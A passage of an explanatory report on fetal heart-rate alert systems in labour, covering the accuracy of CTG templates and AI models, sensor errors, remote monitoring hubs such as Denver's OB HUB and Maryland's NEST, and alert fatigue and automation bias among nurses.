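Whether an alert counts as false can depend on who checks it. The panel that reviewed clinicians' readings for GE HealthCare, for example, rejected many of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the three experts who graded the 552 Czech recordings put 275 of them in the middle grade, "suspect", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

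*Association between different types and characteristics of fetal deceleration during labour* (2025), by Fogelberg, Dahlbäck and colleagues, notes that the official templates also differ in which decelerations they classify as suspicious or pathological. In that study, late and prolonged decelerations were strongly associated with acidaemia, while variable decelerations had little or no association with it, so a template that flags variable decelerations will produce many false alarms.

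*Contraction frequency and acidemia at birth* reports how the same tracings, from 328 acidaemic babies and 677 others, were graded under two templates: the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) template from 2015 and the Swedish template from 2017. Only 23 of the acidaemic babies had tracings graded normal under the FIGO template, compared with 87 under the Swedish one. However, far fewer of the healthy babies also had tracings graded normal under the FIGO template, 241 compared with 547. A third of the babies in the study were acidaemic by design, so its raw numbers exaggerate the predictive value. The table applies the study's rates to 10,000 labours with 100 acidaemic babies, and assumes an alert for every tracing not graded normal.

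| Template | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGO 2015 | 93 | 7 | about 6,380 | 1.4% |
| Swedish 2017 | 73 | 27 | about 1,900 | 3.7% |

Switching from the FIGO template to the Swedish one spares about 4,480 women a false alarm but misses 20 more acidaemic babies. Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, judge both templates to have limited accuracy and have built a new one around the features most strongly tied to acidaemia. Gyllencreutz, Gröndal and colleagues (2026), in *Fetal heart rate patterns associated with acidemia at fetal blood sampling*, describe a second test, in which a blood sample from the baby's scalp is used to check a worrying tracing. This improves specificity but needs a clinician at the bedside.

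Automated reading has the same limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a review from August 2026, reports that AI for CTG usually has an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70. It cites a multicentre model with an AUC of about 0.68 for a pH below 7.20, similar to that of expert clinicians.

The neural network trained on more than 35,000 births had a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 14%, compared with 31% and 15% for clinicians. If those rates held for the hypothetical 10,000 labours with 20 harmed babies, the network would detect 10 of the 20, four more than clinicians would, and issue about 1,400 false alarms. About 0.7% of its alerts would be true, compared with 0.4% for clinicians. Detecting four more babies would matter a great deal, but the nurse answering the alerts would barely notice the difference, because more than 99% would be false in either case.

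### When the signal is wrong

Some errors begin at the sensor. A Doppler monitor estimates the interval between heartbeats by comparing the incoming signal with a stored stretch of several beats. This technique, called autocorrelation, loses less of the signal than older methods did, but *Electrohysterography for Uterine Contractility Monitoring* notes that it gives only an approximate interval. The contraction belt senses tension in the abdominal wall rather than pressure in the womb, so the woman's build and position affect its readings. If the belt misplaces the peak of a contraction, software may mistake a harmless early deceleration for a late one, or the reverse.

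Recording the mother's pulse as the baby's is especially dangerous because the rises in her pulse as she pushes can look like a healthy baby's accelerations, so no alarm may sound. Oppenheimer, Colussi and colleagues (2026), in *The Proportion of Birth Asphyxia Associated With Maternal Heart Rate Artifact*, had three experts examine the last two hours of monitoring in 34 Canadian legal cases of birth asphyxia (harm from lack of oxygen around birth). In 13 of them, the experts judged that the mother's pulse on the tracing had delayed the delivery, by 44 minutes on average. Nine of the 13 were in the second stage of labour. The tracings in these 13 cases looked abnormal only 14.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% in the other cases, and nothing in the records suggested that any caregiver had noticed the mix-up.

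Because legal cases are a selected group, the study cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary labours. Every case had also ended badly, which may have biased the experts' estimates of delay. However, the study identifies a kind of missed case that no alert rule can catch if it assumes the displayed heart rate is correct.

The remedy is to measure the mother's pulse separately and compare it with the fetal heart rate reading. Philips' product page, *Avalon FM30 Fetal monitor*, describes an automatic check of this kind. Varisco and colleagues report some support for it from Tarvonen and colleagues' study of 213,798 Finnish births. Babies monitored by ultrasound alone were 2.2 times as likely to have a pH below 7.00 as babies monitored by scalp electrode or by ultrasound with a separate sensor for the mother's pulse. The study did not assign the sensors at random, but the difference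 remained after adjustment for risk factors related to the mother, baby and delivery.

Twins raise a similar problem, because two ultrasound sensors can both pick up the same baby and leave the other unmonitored. Comparing the channels helps here too. Published accuracy figures give little indication of how often this happens, because many studies exclude twins, including those by Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner and by Breda and colleagues.

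Alert limits designed for general wards cause another kind of error. Pregnancy raises a healthy woman's resting pulse by roughly 10 to 20 beats a minute, and labour raises it further, so a standard adult sepsis screen that counts any pulse above 90 as a warning sign will flag many women who are well. Unadjusted limits can also lead to missed cases. A blood pressure of 145/92 would cause little concern on a general ward, but in late pregnancy it may be the first sign of pre-eclampsia.

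### Signal loss and asphyxia

The tracing loses signal most often while the mother is pushing. According to *Intrapartum cardiotocographic patterns and perinatal outcomes in extremely preterm births*, only FIGO's guideline defines an acceptable amount of signal loss, up to 20%. Developers tend to discard poor recordings. Karmakar and colleagues cite studies that discarded up to 35% of records before training a model. Breda and colleagues kept only births with a signal for at least 70% of the last half hour, which limited their data to vaginal births. A model's published accuracy may therefore apply only to the women who are easiest to monitor.

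Yesil's November 2026 article, *Fetal monitor signal loss warns of asphyxia risk*, reported that heavy signal loss "triples" the likelihood of asphyxia. The underlying study, published in the *International Journal of Gynecology & Obstetrics*, covered 46,662 labours in three groups, two Australian and one Czech. It compared babies whose scalp electrodes lost more than 30% of the signal with babies monitored by ultrasound with little loss. The odds of asphyxia were 3.14 times as high with heavy signal loss on an electrode by one method of adjustment and 2.08 times by another. In absolute terms, there was about one extra case for every 44 such births.

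The comparison changes both the sensor and the amount of signal loss. Clinicians often attach a scalp electrode because they are already worried about the baby, so part of the extra risk may have been there before the signal failed. The results also varied between the groups. The main group, 32,242 Australian labours with 860 cases of asphyxia, matches the one Karmakar and colleagues analysed in 2025, so the new study is largely a reanalysis of the same births.

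The 2025 analysis by Karmakar and colleagues found a smaller effect. The adjusted odds of asphyxia were 1.47 times as high with a poor recording (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.81). A recording counted as poor if more than 30% of the signal was missing or if the mother's and baby's heart rates coincided more than 1% of the time. Clinicians may not see how poor a recording is, because the monitor smooths over short gaps before it draws the heart-rate trace.

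Signal loss alone would be almost useless as an alert, though. In the Australian data, 3.2% of babies with poor recordings had asphyxia, against 2.6% of the rest. An alert for every poor recording would have flagged 19% of the women and caught 22% of the cases, hardly better than choosing women at random. The finding does support modest precautions. Software should not treat a missing signal as a sign that the baby is well, and a nurse who sees one should have somebody check the baby and the sensor promptly.

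### Earlier or more accurate

Making the software wait longer before it sends an alert reduces false alarms but can cause it to miss more cases. Suppose the software in the first example waits 10 minutes, and half of its 998 false alarms come from patterns that would clear within another 20 minutes. Extending the wait to 30 minutes removes 499 false alarms and raises the predictive value from 1.6% to 3.1%, but all 16 true alerts arrive 20 minutes later. If two of those babies deteriorate before the 30 minutes are up, sensitivity drops to 70%.

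Varisco and colleagues describe a study by Elliott and colleagues in which software graded tracings from the last three hours of labour on a five-colour scale. Among 60 babies with acidaemia and brain injury, only 8.3% reached red, the most severe grade, and they stayed there for 5.2 minutes on average. A rule requiring 30 minutes of red before an alert would have missed nearly all of these babies. A less severe grade lasts longer, and alerting on it catches more affected babies but also flags more healthy ones.

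It is also unclear how early the heart rate gives useful warning. Furukawa and colleagues, in the same review, compared 132 acidaemic babies with 1,498 others over the last five hours of labour, and the total area of the decelerations differed clearly between the groups only in the last two hours. Devoe reports a window of at least three hours for the Fetal Reserve Index, but those data are preliminary and come from the index's developers. Devoe also warns that current AI models may be better at recognising harm after the event than at identifying babies whose risk is changing while there is time to act.

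Clark and colleagues tested a decision rule that allowed 30 minutes to evaluate a Category II tracing and 30 more to deliver the baby. Varisco and colleagues report that the rule would have led to intervention for 55 of 120 acidaemic babies, compared with 36 in actual practice. Even under ideal conditions, it would therefore have missed more than half of them.

### Unequal errors

Accuracy measured at one hospital may not hold at another. Xiao and colleagues, whose work Varisco and colleagues review, trained a model on the Czech recordings, where it had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 74%. On 784 recordings from a second source, sensitivity fell to 44% and specificity to 66%, so the model flagged 44% of the acidaemic babies and 34% of the healthy ones, which is not far from guessing. The Korean model's accuracy held up much better, but it predicted obstetricians' labels, and all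 its hospitals were in one country.

A larger abdomen makes both belts less reliable, so there is good reason to expect differences by body size. The measured effect in Melbourne was small, with a median body mass index of 24 both in women with poor recordings and in those with better ones. This offers little reassurance for an American hospital where many more women are obese. Poorer signal quality also does not necessarily mean more missed cases, which nobody seems to have measured by body size.

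There is even less evidence on ethnicity. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* lists population bias among the problems that AI-based CTG has yet to address. No published study appears to have compared false alarms and missed cases between ethnic groups for any alert system used in labour.

Alert software that never receives a woman's race can still make more errors for some racial groups than for others. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen by shining light through the skin, tend to read too high on dark skin, so an alert set at 95% oxygen saturation will miss more Black women who are short of oxygen. Fetal ultrasound does not depend on skin colour, so this particular fault should not affect readings of the baby's heart rate. Leaving race out can still be the right choice. An American calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean used to give Black and Hispanic women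 lower odds purely because of their ethnicity, and its developers removed that adjustment in 2021.

Even with a perfect sensor, software that is equally sensitive in two groups of women will miss more cases in the group at higher risk. If 20 babies per 10,000 labours are harmed in one group and 40 in the other, software with 80% sensitivity will miss 4 in the first and 8 in the second. Training data can add a further bias. If staff respond more slowly to some women, fewer of their babies are rescued, and a model trained on outcomes may treat the effects of slow care as biological risk.

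So the claim fails logically, though that does not show that any particular system is unfair. Testing a system for unfairness requires counting its errors by group, which is slow for missed cases. If a minority makes up a tenth of the women and its risk is average, a hospital system would need about 500,000 labours to record 100 harmed babies in that group. False alarms are far easier to count. At a specificity of 90%, every 1,000 labours in a group produce about 100 false alarms, so a large hospital system could compare its main ethnic groups within a year or so.

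## What remote nurses, bedside nurses and physicians do with an alert

Because most alerts are false, hospitals usually want a clinician to check each one before anyone changes a woman's care. Health systems call this human oversight. It requires a clinician who has enough information to judge whether the alert is true, the time to look, the skill to read the tracing, and the authority to act on the alert or dismiss it.

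*Monitoring Fetal Health* (Scerbo and Abuhamad, 2015) describes a birth at which two nurses missed a fetal heart rate tracing that had been abnormal for at least 90 minutes. The mother, a healthy woman of 29, pushed for about two hours, and her son was born limp and blue, with a blood pH of 6.70. He later had seizures and will probably be severely disabled. The hospital had assigned the nurses to a 40-inch monitor that showed the tracings from 16 rooms in small windows, and both said afterwards that they "just didn't see the bad tracings". The obstetrician was busy with another complicated birth throughout.

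The nurses had time to look, but each window showed only about ten minutes of tracing, which makes a slow decline hard to spot. The obstetrician had authority but no time to look at the tracings. Scerbo and Abuhamad's team had also asked volunteers to watch one, two or four simulated tracings. The volunteers missed more of the important changes as the number of tracings rose and as time went on, even though they were alone and had nothing else to do. This is a good argument for software that monitors tracings constantly and directs a nurse to those that need attention.

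A remote monitoring hub can provide nurses with the time and skill to monitor a woman, but they lack the authority to treat her. A remote nurse's alert therefore helps only if she reaches a nurse or physician who can treat the woman and persuades them to act.

### Denver's OB HUB

The two Denver hospitals that tried Vigilance in 2021 have published the most detailed procedure. They called their hub OB HUB. One is a teaching hospital and the other a community hospital, and together they handle more than 6,000 births a year. About a fifth of their night-shift nurses had less than two years' experience on a labour ward. Both hospitals had regular training, emergency drills and group reviews of tracings every four hours, but each had recently had a bad outcome that its leaders attributed to a mishandled tracing.

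The hospitals converted a room beside the community hospital's labour ward into a hub with screens showing the tracings from both sites. They aimed to have one nurse from each hospital on duty there at all times, working in six-hour blocks, and provided standing desks and exercise equipment to limit fatigue. Hub nurses needed at least two years' experience in labour and delivery, and those chosen averaged 19 years. They had four hours of training in the software, the call scripts and how to document calls.

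An alert then went through these steps:

1. The software highlighted a tracing after a worrying pattern had lasted 30 minutes.
2. The hub nurse checked whether the alert was accurate and whether the tracing might need a response. If not, she took it no further.
3. If it might, she read the woman's electronic record to see whether the bedside team had noticed the pattern and was treating it.
4. If she found no documentation within 30 minutes, or thought the woman needed something more, she phoned the bedside nurse to discuss the tracing and the plan.
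5. If that was not enough, she could tell the charge nurse, who runs the shift, go up the chain of command, or call a "Code EFM", which summons the whole team to evaluate the tracing at once.

The hospitals wanted these calls to confirm that the bedside team had seen the problem and to discuss what else might help, but not to direct care. In Becker's Hospital Review's *SCL Health deploying AI-powered obstetrics command center* (2022), Deb Lowery, who ran the service, says the displays help the hub nurse decide which tracing "warrants a more focused look at the bedside".

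The weak point is the delay this can cause. If the bedside team has not noticed a pattern, the software waits 30 minutes before sending an alert, and the hub nurse may then wait another 30 for somebody to chart a response. Her first call could come an hour after the pattern began. However, the written procedure is ambiguous. It can also mean that she checks for charting from the 30 minutes before the alert, in which case she would call within minutes of receiving it. A hospital copying the procedure should decide which meaning applies before it opens a hub.

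The table shows how much the choice matters. The assumptions are that the physician arrives within 30 minutes on the slow path and within five minutes on the fast path, and that a caesarean takes 30 minutes from decision to birth.

| Event | Slow path (minute) | Fast path (minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying pattern begins | 0 | 0 |
| Software alerts the hub | 30 | 30 |
| Hub nurse calls the bedside | 60 | 33 |
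| Physician reaches the woman | 90 | 38 |
| Birth by caesarean | 120 | 68 |

In the study by Furukawa and colleagues, the tracings of acidaemic and healthy babies differed clearly only in the last two hours of labour, and the slow path would use up all of that time. But Denver's procedure allowed an earlier call if the hub nurse thought the woman needed more treatment, and the bedside team could act at any point without waiting for the hub. The hour is therefore the delay when the hub nurse follows the timings exactly and the bedside team has missed the problem, and the hub exists largely to catch such cases.

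Hub nurses who read the record before calling avoid many unnecessary calls to busy bedside nurses. However, the record can lag behind the care. A bedside nurse who is turning the woman and stopping the oxytocin may not chart anything for 20 minutes, and the hub's call will then interrupt her work. It is more dangerous for the hub nurse to assume that a charted measure has solved the problem. A note that the team has repositioned the woman shows that somebody noticed the problem, but not that repositioning was enough, so the hub nurse has to keep watching the tracing.

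### What a useful call contains

*Fetal Assessment and Safe Care During Labor* (2026), a guide from the National Certification Corporation, the American body that certifies nurses in fetal monitoring, lists what clinicians should tell each other about an indeterminate or abnormal tracing. They should describe the heart rate pattern and how long it has been developing, the state of the labour, the drugs the woman has had, what the team has tried, and how mother and baby responded. They should also say who already knows about the tracing and agree on what to do if it does not improve.

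The hub nurse can scroll back through hours of tracing and say when the variability began to fall. The bedside nurse knows whether the woman has just had an epidural, is bleeding, or dislodged the belt when she turned over. If the hub nurse only reports the alert during a call, the two nurses miss the chance to combine this information.

The guide also recommends that callers state the urgency explicitly, with phrases such as "come to the bedside now" or "within 30 min". Otherwise, a tired physician may take a request for help as an update. If the tracing stays worrying after the first measures, the guide's next step is to activate a team response.

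How physicians respond to an alert may matter as much as how quickly they receive it. The guide describes a study by Shields and colleagues in which six hospitals adopted a standard plan for managing Category II tracings with recurrent significant decelerations. Low Apgar scores fell by 24%, severe unexpected newborn complications fell by 26.6%, and caesareans fell slightly. The researchers compared these hospitals with 23 others in the same system that did not use the plan, but they did not assign hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement. Still, a hospital that buys alerts without agreeing how its physicians will respond is probably leaving out something important.

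### Maryland's NEST and other designs

The University of Maryland Medical System's hub, NEST, began in the summer of 2024 and covers every labour in seven hospitals, about 9,000 births a year, according to Janard (2025) in *UMMS Rolls Out Virtual 'NEST' to Support Bedside Care Teams*. PeriGen's software sorts the tracings by urgency, and nurses in an office in Linthicum, Maryland, verify what it flags.

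TechTarget's *Using remote fetal monitoring to enhance labor and delivery* reports a staff of 16 nurses. Each needs national certification in fetal monitoring and at least five years of current labour and delivery experience, compared with two years in Denver. If all 16 work 36 hours a week, about three can be on duty at a time. In a large trial that the National Certification Corporation cites, first-time mothers whose labour was not electively induced spent an average of 14 hours on the labour ward. If NEST's patients stayed that long, it would have about 14 women to watch at any moment, or roughly five for each nurse on duty. The true number is probably lower, since women who have given birth before tend to have shorter labours.

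NEST's nurses decide whether to contact the hospital about an alert. Sometimes the software flags a pattern that the woman's clinical notes already explain. If they call, the team on site may choose to keep watching. Cristina Haas, NEST's nurse manager, told TechTarget that her nurses act as a "timekeeper", learning the physician's plan and tracking how long it has been running, and do not recommend what the physician should do.

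The "no recommendations" rule suits Category II tracings. ACOG sets no time limit on watching them, and a physician who plans to reassess in half an hour can easily be busy with another patient for an hour. A nurse who phones after the half hour gives a useful reminder without challenging anyone's judgement. The rule is less suitable when the plan is wrong. An experienced nurse who thinks the baby needs delivering now should be able to say so, but under a strict reading of the rule she would ask about the plan instead. NEST has published no time limits for calls and had no outcome data to share when TechTarget reported on it.

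At OSF HealthCare, which opened a hub in October 2025, the remote nurse checks the chart when the software's colour code suggests that a woman needs treatment. If the bedside nurse has charted the treatment, the remote nurse does not act unless the pattern continues. She then calls the bedside nurse to talk through what the bedside nurse might not have tried. Kate Johnson, who manages the service, describes this rule in Cheney (2025), *How to Implement Virtual Monitoring in Labor and Delivery*, but does not say how long the pattern has to continue before the remote nurse calls.

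A hub in New Orleans handles delay better. Its nurses flag a tracing after 30 minutes in Category II, or sooner if they are worried by a feature such as recurrent late decelerations. Over two and a half years, they identified persistent Category II tracings in 1,232 of 9,088 deliveries, or 13.6%. The National Certification Corporation cites a study of ten American hospitals in which 84% of labours included some Category II tracing. Together, the 30-minute rule and the nurses' judgement seem to filter out most of the tracings that would otherwise prompt a call, although the hospitals differ.

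Other designs have no remote nurse. The system in *Reducing primary cesarean delivery rate* pages the labour ward's staff to re-evaluate the woman. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* describes a display that shows each woman as a rectangle on a picture of the whole ward and draws clinicians' attention to those whose condition is changing.

| Design | Who checks the alert first | What prompts a call to the bedside |
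|---|---|---|
| OB HUB, Denver | Hub nurse | No charted response within 30 minutes, or a need for more treatment |
| NEST, Maryland | Hub nurse | The nurse's judgement after checking the notes |
| OSF HealthCare | Hub nurse | No charted treatment, or a pattern that continues despite it |
| Direct paging | Ward staff | No call needed |

Direct paging is faster and reaches people who can examine the woman, but it also sends every false alarm to the nurses with the least time to deal with it. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* reports that in general hospital care, a central team of technicians dismissed about half of the alerts from wearable sensors before a nurse saw them.

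Labour wards could not simply copy that arrangement. In *Fetal Heart Monitoring*, the Association of Women's Health, Obstetric and Neonatal Nurses (AWHONN), the specialty's main American body, says hospitals should not delegate fetal heart monitoring to unlicensed staff, because it takes advanced assessment and clinical judgement. On that view, only a qualified clinician should dismiss a fetal alert.

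The best design may be for software to page bedside staff immediately about a collapsing heart rate, when a call from the hub would only waste time, and to send slower, less certain patterns to the hub first.

### Hard cases

A hub nurse may dismiss a true alert because she mistakes the decelerations for a harmless kind, and in Denver the procedure didn't require anyone else to review her decision. Having a nurse screen the alerts always lowers sensitivity somewhat. If software catches 80% of babies in trouble and the hub nurse passes on 90% of those alerts, the two together catch 72%. The bedside team may still notice the problem. At Denver's teaching hospital, the team reviewed every tracing with the hub nurse on the phone, but up to four hours could pass between reviews.

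The risk grows if the bedside nurse assumes all is well because the hub hasn't raised a concern. This is a form of automation bias, even though a person decided to dismiss the alert. A hospital can reduce the harm by having the hub nurse record why she dismissed an alert, setting the software to alert again if the pattern continues, and having a colleague review a sample of dismissals every week. Denver's published results don't include a count of dismissed alerts, so outsiders can't tell how often its nurses were wrong to dismiss one.

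Disagreement between the two nurses is harder to settle because either could be right. The hub nurse may see a slow loss of variability that is hard to notice from inside the room, while the bedside nurse may know that the woman has just had an opioid, which can temporarily reduce variability. Haas says of her team, "We don't see people; we see the data." She means this as a protection against racial bias, but it also leaves remote nurses without information that a nurse in the room has.

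Denver's hub nurse could bypass her colleague and go to the charge nurse, or call a Code EFM. Scerbo and Abuhamad want a similar chain of command on every labour ward so that staff can resolve disagreements quickly. But a nurse may hesitate to report on someone she will work beside next week. NEST's nurses visit the hospitals, invite ward staff to the hub and send monthly notes of praise, partly to make difficult calls easier. Haas says the hub has also helped new nurses to escalate concerns. It would also help to have a rule that, if the nurses still disagree after one call, a physician, midwife or senior nurse goes to see the woman without waiting for them to settle it.

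The obstetrician may be in surgery when the call comes, much as in Scerbo and Abuhamad's case. A hub nurse can make sure somebody knows about the tracing, but she cannot operate, so escalation depends on the hospital having a second physician who can arrive in time. A small hospital may not have one at night. The hub might still help by noticing the trouble early enough for a backup physician to drive in. If the procedure only requires the nurse to notify "the physician", she may leave a message outside an operating theatre and think her job is done. The procedure should specify who the backup is and how many minutes she waits before calling them.

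Two women may also need attention at once. If NEST's nurses flagged tracings at the New Orleans rate, they would deal with about 1,220 persistent patterns a year, or three or four a day. If the patterns arose at random times and each took an hour to resolve, about one in eight, or around three a week, would begin while another was still unresolved.

When alerts come in for two women at once, two hub nurses can call about both, and software that ranks the women by urgency helps them choose which call to make first. But if both women are in the same hospital and it has only one operating team, the physician on site has to decide who goes first, and the software's ranking is a poor basis for that decision unless somebody has examined both women. Scerbo and Abuhamad point out that enlarging one tracing on a shared display shrinks or hides the other patients' tracings, so one hub nurse should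 keep watching all the tracings while the other deals with the emergency.

Finally, the hub may be unstaffed. About 10% of OB HUB's shifts had no hub nurse because managers had moved her back to the labour ward to keep staffing there safe. The extra check was therefore missing when the wards were shortest of staff. The hospitals had set up the software on computers in the hub room, so its alerts probably went unseen too. Bedside nurses should know when the hub is closed, and alerts should go to them or the charge nurse until it reopens.

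Some evidence suggests that continuous cover matters. *The Regional Centralization of Electronic Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* studied a Japanese network in which specialists advised the obstetricians at smaller hospitals. Acidaemia did not fall across the district as a whole, but it did fall in the subgroup where the network ran 24 hours a day and staff complied with it. This evidence is weak because the benefit appeared only in a subgroup, and hospitals that maintain constant cover and compliance may also be better run in other ways.

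### In the hub or at the bedside

Staffing a hub with experienced nurses takes them away from women in labour, an objection nurses have raised. Griggs and Woodard (2019), in *Implementation of the Fetal Monitor Safety Nurse Role*, surveyed 30 nurses who had taken turns watching all the tracings on a ward from a screen away from the main nurses' station. The nurses thought the role made care safer and were comfortable telling colleagues about a worrying tracing. They also said the hospital did not have enough staff to support the role safely, and worried about keeping a nurse away from patients when the ward was full.

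Remote nurses cannot adjust the ultrasound sensors or reposition women. These tasks take about a third of a labour nurse's shift, according to AuntMinnie's *Ultrasound fetal monitoring takes time for maternity nurses*, so a short-staffed ward may send the hub worse tracings. In *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, an obstetrician recalls that before central monitors a clinician had to stand at the bedside to read the strip, and says the change "removed human beings from the bedside". A hub in another building could take this further if managers use it to justify having fewer staff on the ward.

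Hospitals also have a reasonable case for centralised monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *Technology-enabled Care* (2026) argues that it makes patients' monitors easier to review and allows a swift response. An expert in a hub can advise a novice in any of seven hospitals at night, while an expert on the ward can help her own patient and perhaps a colleague next door. Hub work may also let nurses who can no longer manage 12 hours on their feet stay in clinical practice. Even a well-staffed ward has gaps, for example when a nurse covering a colleague's break has to follow a second woman's tracing from another room.

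Keeping two nurses in a hub around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time posts before holidays and sickness. The six-month Denver trial had a budget of $385,000, including equipment, software and salaries, or about $150 for each of the 2,582 births studied. The same two nurses could instead have given each hospital an additional experienced nurse on every shift.

Professional bodies accept remote nursing as an addition to the bedside team. The American Nurses Association's *Principles of Virtual Nursing* (2025) says that virtual nurses should "support, but not supplant" the staff hospitals count in their nursing ratios. It also calls for a clear division of roles and holds remote nurses to the same professional standards as bedside nurses. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* similarly says that software should support nurses'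 judgement, not replace it. Neither principle specifies who must respond to an alert, or how fast. Nursing leaders convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) listed unclear accountability among the main risks of AI in their work.

AWHONN's *Staffing Standards Executive Summary* calls for one nurse for each woman receiving oxytocin, because oxytocin is a high-risk drug and the woman needs frequent assessment while it is running. It makes hospital leaders responsible for budgeting for this staffing. A remote nurse can watch the effect of oxytocin on the tracing but cannot turn the pump down, so remote nurses should not count towards that ratio.

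By these standards, a hospital should fill its bedside posts before it staffs a hub, and should hire hub nurses separately so that it doesn't have to choose between the two when somebody calls in sick. OSF HealthCare presents its service this way, telling patients in *Virtual Maternal Fetal Monitoring* that the remote nurses work "in addition to your bedside care team". In Denver, most of the nurses who answered the hospitals' survey thought the hub had improved safety, while most of the physicians and midwives did not. These opinions don't show whether the nurses were more useful in the hub than they would have been on the ward. To find out, a health system would have to give some hospitals a hub and others the same number of extra bedside nurses, and no system appears to have published such a comparison.

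## Alert fatigue and over-reliance

Clinicians can ignore alerts or rely on them so heavily that they stop checking patients themselves. *Hidden Danger! Insidious Postpartum Bleeding After Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (Leiserowitz and Hedriana, 2021) describes a 32-year-old woman who lost 1.2 litres of blood at an emergency caesarean. For the next 90 minutes, her pulse was 110 to 120, her systolic blood pressure stayed around 90, and she breathed 24 to 28 times a minute. Staff judged her stable and silenced all her alarms so that she could rest. Three hours after she reached the recovery room, her nurse found her unresponsive in blood-soaked sheets. Surgeons had to remove her womb, and she spent two days on a ventilator before recovering fully.

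### Telling the failures apart

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond more slowly or less strongly to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. False alarms, which are system errors, can cause it, but so can correct alerts, for example if the software keeps flagging a pattern that the team is already treating.

Heavy workload can also leave alerts unanswered, which can be mistaken for alert fatigue. Bernstein, Catchpole and Kelechi (2022), in *Systems-level factors affecting registered nurses during care of women in labor*, found that task overload, poor equipment and crowded rooms all hampered nurses when a woman was deteriorating. Those obstacles would delay the response to the first alert of a shift as much as to the fiftieth. A nurse may also look at an alert and decide, for good reason, not to act on it (reasoned dismissal). An audit that only counts unanswered alerts cannot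 distinguish between fatigue, workload and reasoned dismissal. It would need to record whether the nurse looked at the alert, what she concluded and what else she was doing.

Leiserowitz and Hedriana treat the recovery-room case as an example of alarm fatigue. But staff had a reason for silencing the alarms and thought the patient was well, so they could equally have made a bad judgement about one patient.

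Automation bias is the opposite of alert fatigue. Clinicians rely on a system's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. A physician might perform a caesarean because of a wrong alert, or a nurse might miss a worrying tracing because no alert appeared. Trusting the absence of an alert is probably the bigger danger on a labour ward. Most alerts there are false, so staff soon learn to doubt them, but nearly every woman without an alert is well, so staff have little reason to suspect the rare case in which the system has missed a problem.

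### What hospitals have counted

The most worrying figures on alarms come from outside labour wards. AWHONN's *Lack of Standardized Alarm Parameters in Clinical Settings* (2016) says nurses face up to 1,000 alerts and alarms a shift, of which 85% to 99% need no intervention, but these figures are for nursing in general. Leiserowitz and Hedriana cite a study of 77 intensive-care beds that recorded 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, 88.8% were false.

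Counts from labour wards are lower. At an urban American teaching hospital, the mothers' monitors averaged 14.3 alarms per patient on the days sampled. *Use of a novel electronic maternal surveillance system to generate automated alerts* reports on 34 rooms that the University of Michigan studied over 91 days. Across all the rooms, a reading met the 2014 maternal warning criteria every 9.6 minutes on average. Many of these readings were probably errors or repeats, because nobody had verified them and one woman with high blood pressure could contribute dozens.

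Michigan's software, AlertWatch:OB, did not page anyone for most of those readings. Across 64 beds, obstetric staff received one page every 2.3 hours, and a nurse with two rooms received one about every 59 hours. Yet *User Perceptions of an Electronic Maternal Alerting System* (Klumpner, Kountanis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the unit's staff, found that 51.4% of those who believed they had been paged said it happened too often. Still, 83% wanted to keep the system. Fewer than half of the staff replied, and the survey did not fully assess alert fatigue.

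No labour ward appears to have published how quickly nurses answer alerts, or whether they slow down as alerts accumulate. American safety guidance lists disabled fetal-monitor alerts as a common hazard, but nobody seems to have counted them. The closest evidence on response times comes from automated sepsis alerts in emergency departments and intensive care. These alerts did not lead to earlier antibiotics, although staff in one study drew blood cultures sooner.

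Staff may also disregard software that is too new to have caused alert fatigue. Slides hosted by HANYS, New York State's hospital association, describe the launch of PeriGen's software at Alexandra Cohen Hospital in March 2023. The hospital had trained everyone who read tracings, but still encountered lack of use, reluctance about AI and a feeling that nurses had lost autonomy. Some staff distrusted the colour cues or confused them with the three tracing categories. The hospital checked usage in August and relaunched the software in September.

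### The Florida contraction alert

*Improving Nurses' Management of Uterine Tachysystole* (Lawrence, Cusanza and colleagues, 2026), from Lee Health, is the only detailed study of how nurses respond to one of these alerts. It examined an AI alert for tachysystole (too-frequent contractions), using system reports and medical records from January 2020 to August 2024. The usual response to tachysystole is to reduce or stop oxytocin, which nurses can do quickly.

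Phase I compared women whose labour was induced before the hospitals introduced the alert with women induced afterwards. The number of tachysystole episodes did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.626), nor did the nurses' use of the main remedy, reducing or stopping oxytocin (p = 0.603). These results do not rule out an effect of the alert.

In phase II, the alert was already running and the researchers offered nurses a training module on tachysystole. Only 66 of the 210 labour nurses completed it. The results were mixed:

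| Measure before and after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Tachysystole among all births | No significant change (p = 0.945) |
| Tachysystole with a Category II or III tracing | No significant change (p = 0.070) |
| Number of prolonged alerts | No significant change (p = 0.377) |
| Timely, evidence-based treatment when the tracing was Category II or III | Improved (p < 0.001) |

PeriGen's *Improving Uterine Tachysystole Management* reports that compliance with recommended practice rose from 34.7% to 61.2%. This is a large rise of 26.5 percentage points, which PeriGen describes as a 76% improvement. PeriGen credits the combination of its software and training. But the alert was in place both before and after the training, and nobody tested the training without it, so the study cannot show that the alert contributed.

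Training may not explain the whole rise in compliance from 34.7% to 61.2% either. If the 66 trained nurses had cared for their proportionate share of the women, about 31%, and reached 100% compliance while everyone else stayed at 34.7%, overall compliance would have been only about 55%. Perhaps the trained nurses influenced their colleagues or handled more of these cases, or something else at the hospitals changed. Lawrence and colleagues urge caution because so few nurses took the module.

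Treatment improved while the number of prolonged alerts stayed the same, perhaps partly because not every alert calls for the same response. ACOG suggests treating persistent tachysystole when it accompanies a Category III tracing or a Category II tracing with high-risk features. A nurse who sees frequent contractions and a healthy tracing may reasonably watch for a while, and the alert will continue. A long alert is therefore poor evidence of fatigue unless somebody also checks the tracing. The study did not measure fatigue, but its results suggest that nurses' knowledge of what to do mattered at least as much as the on-screen alert.

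### Reducing the number of alerts
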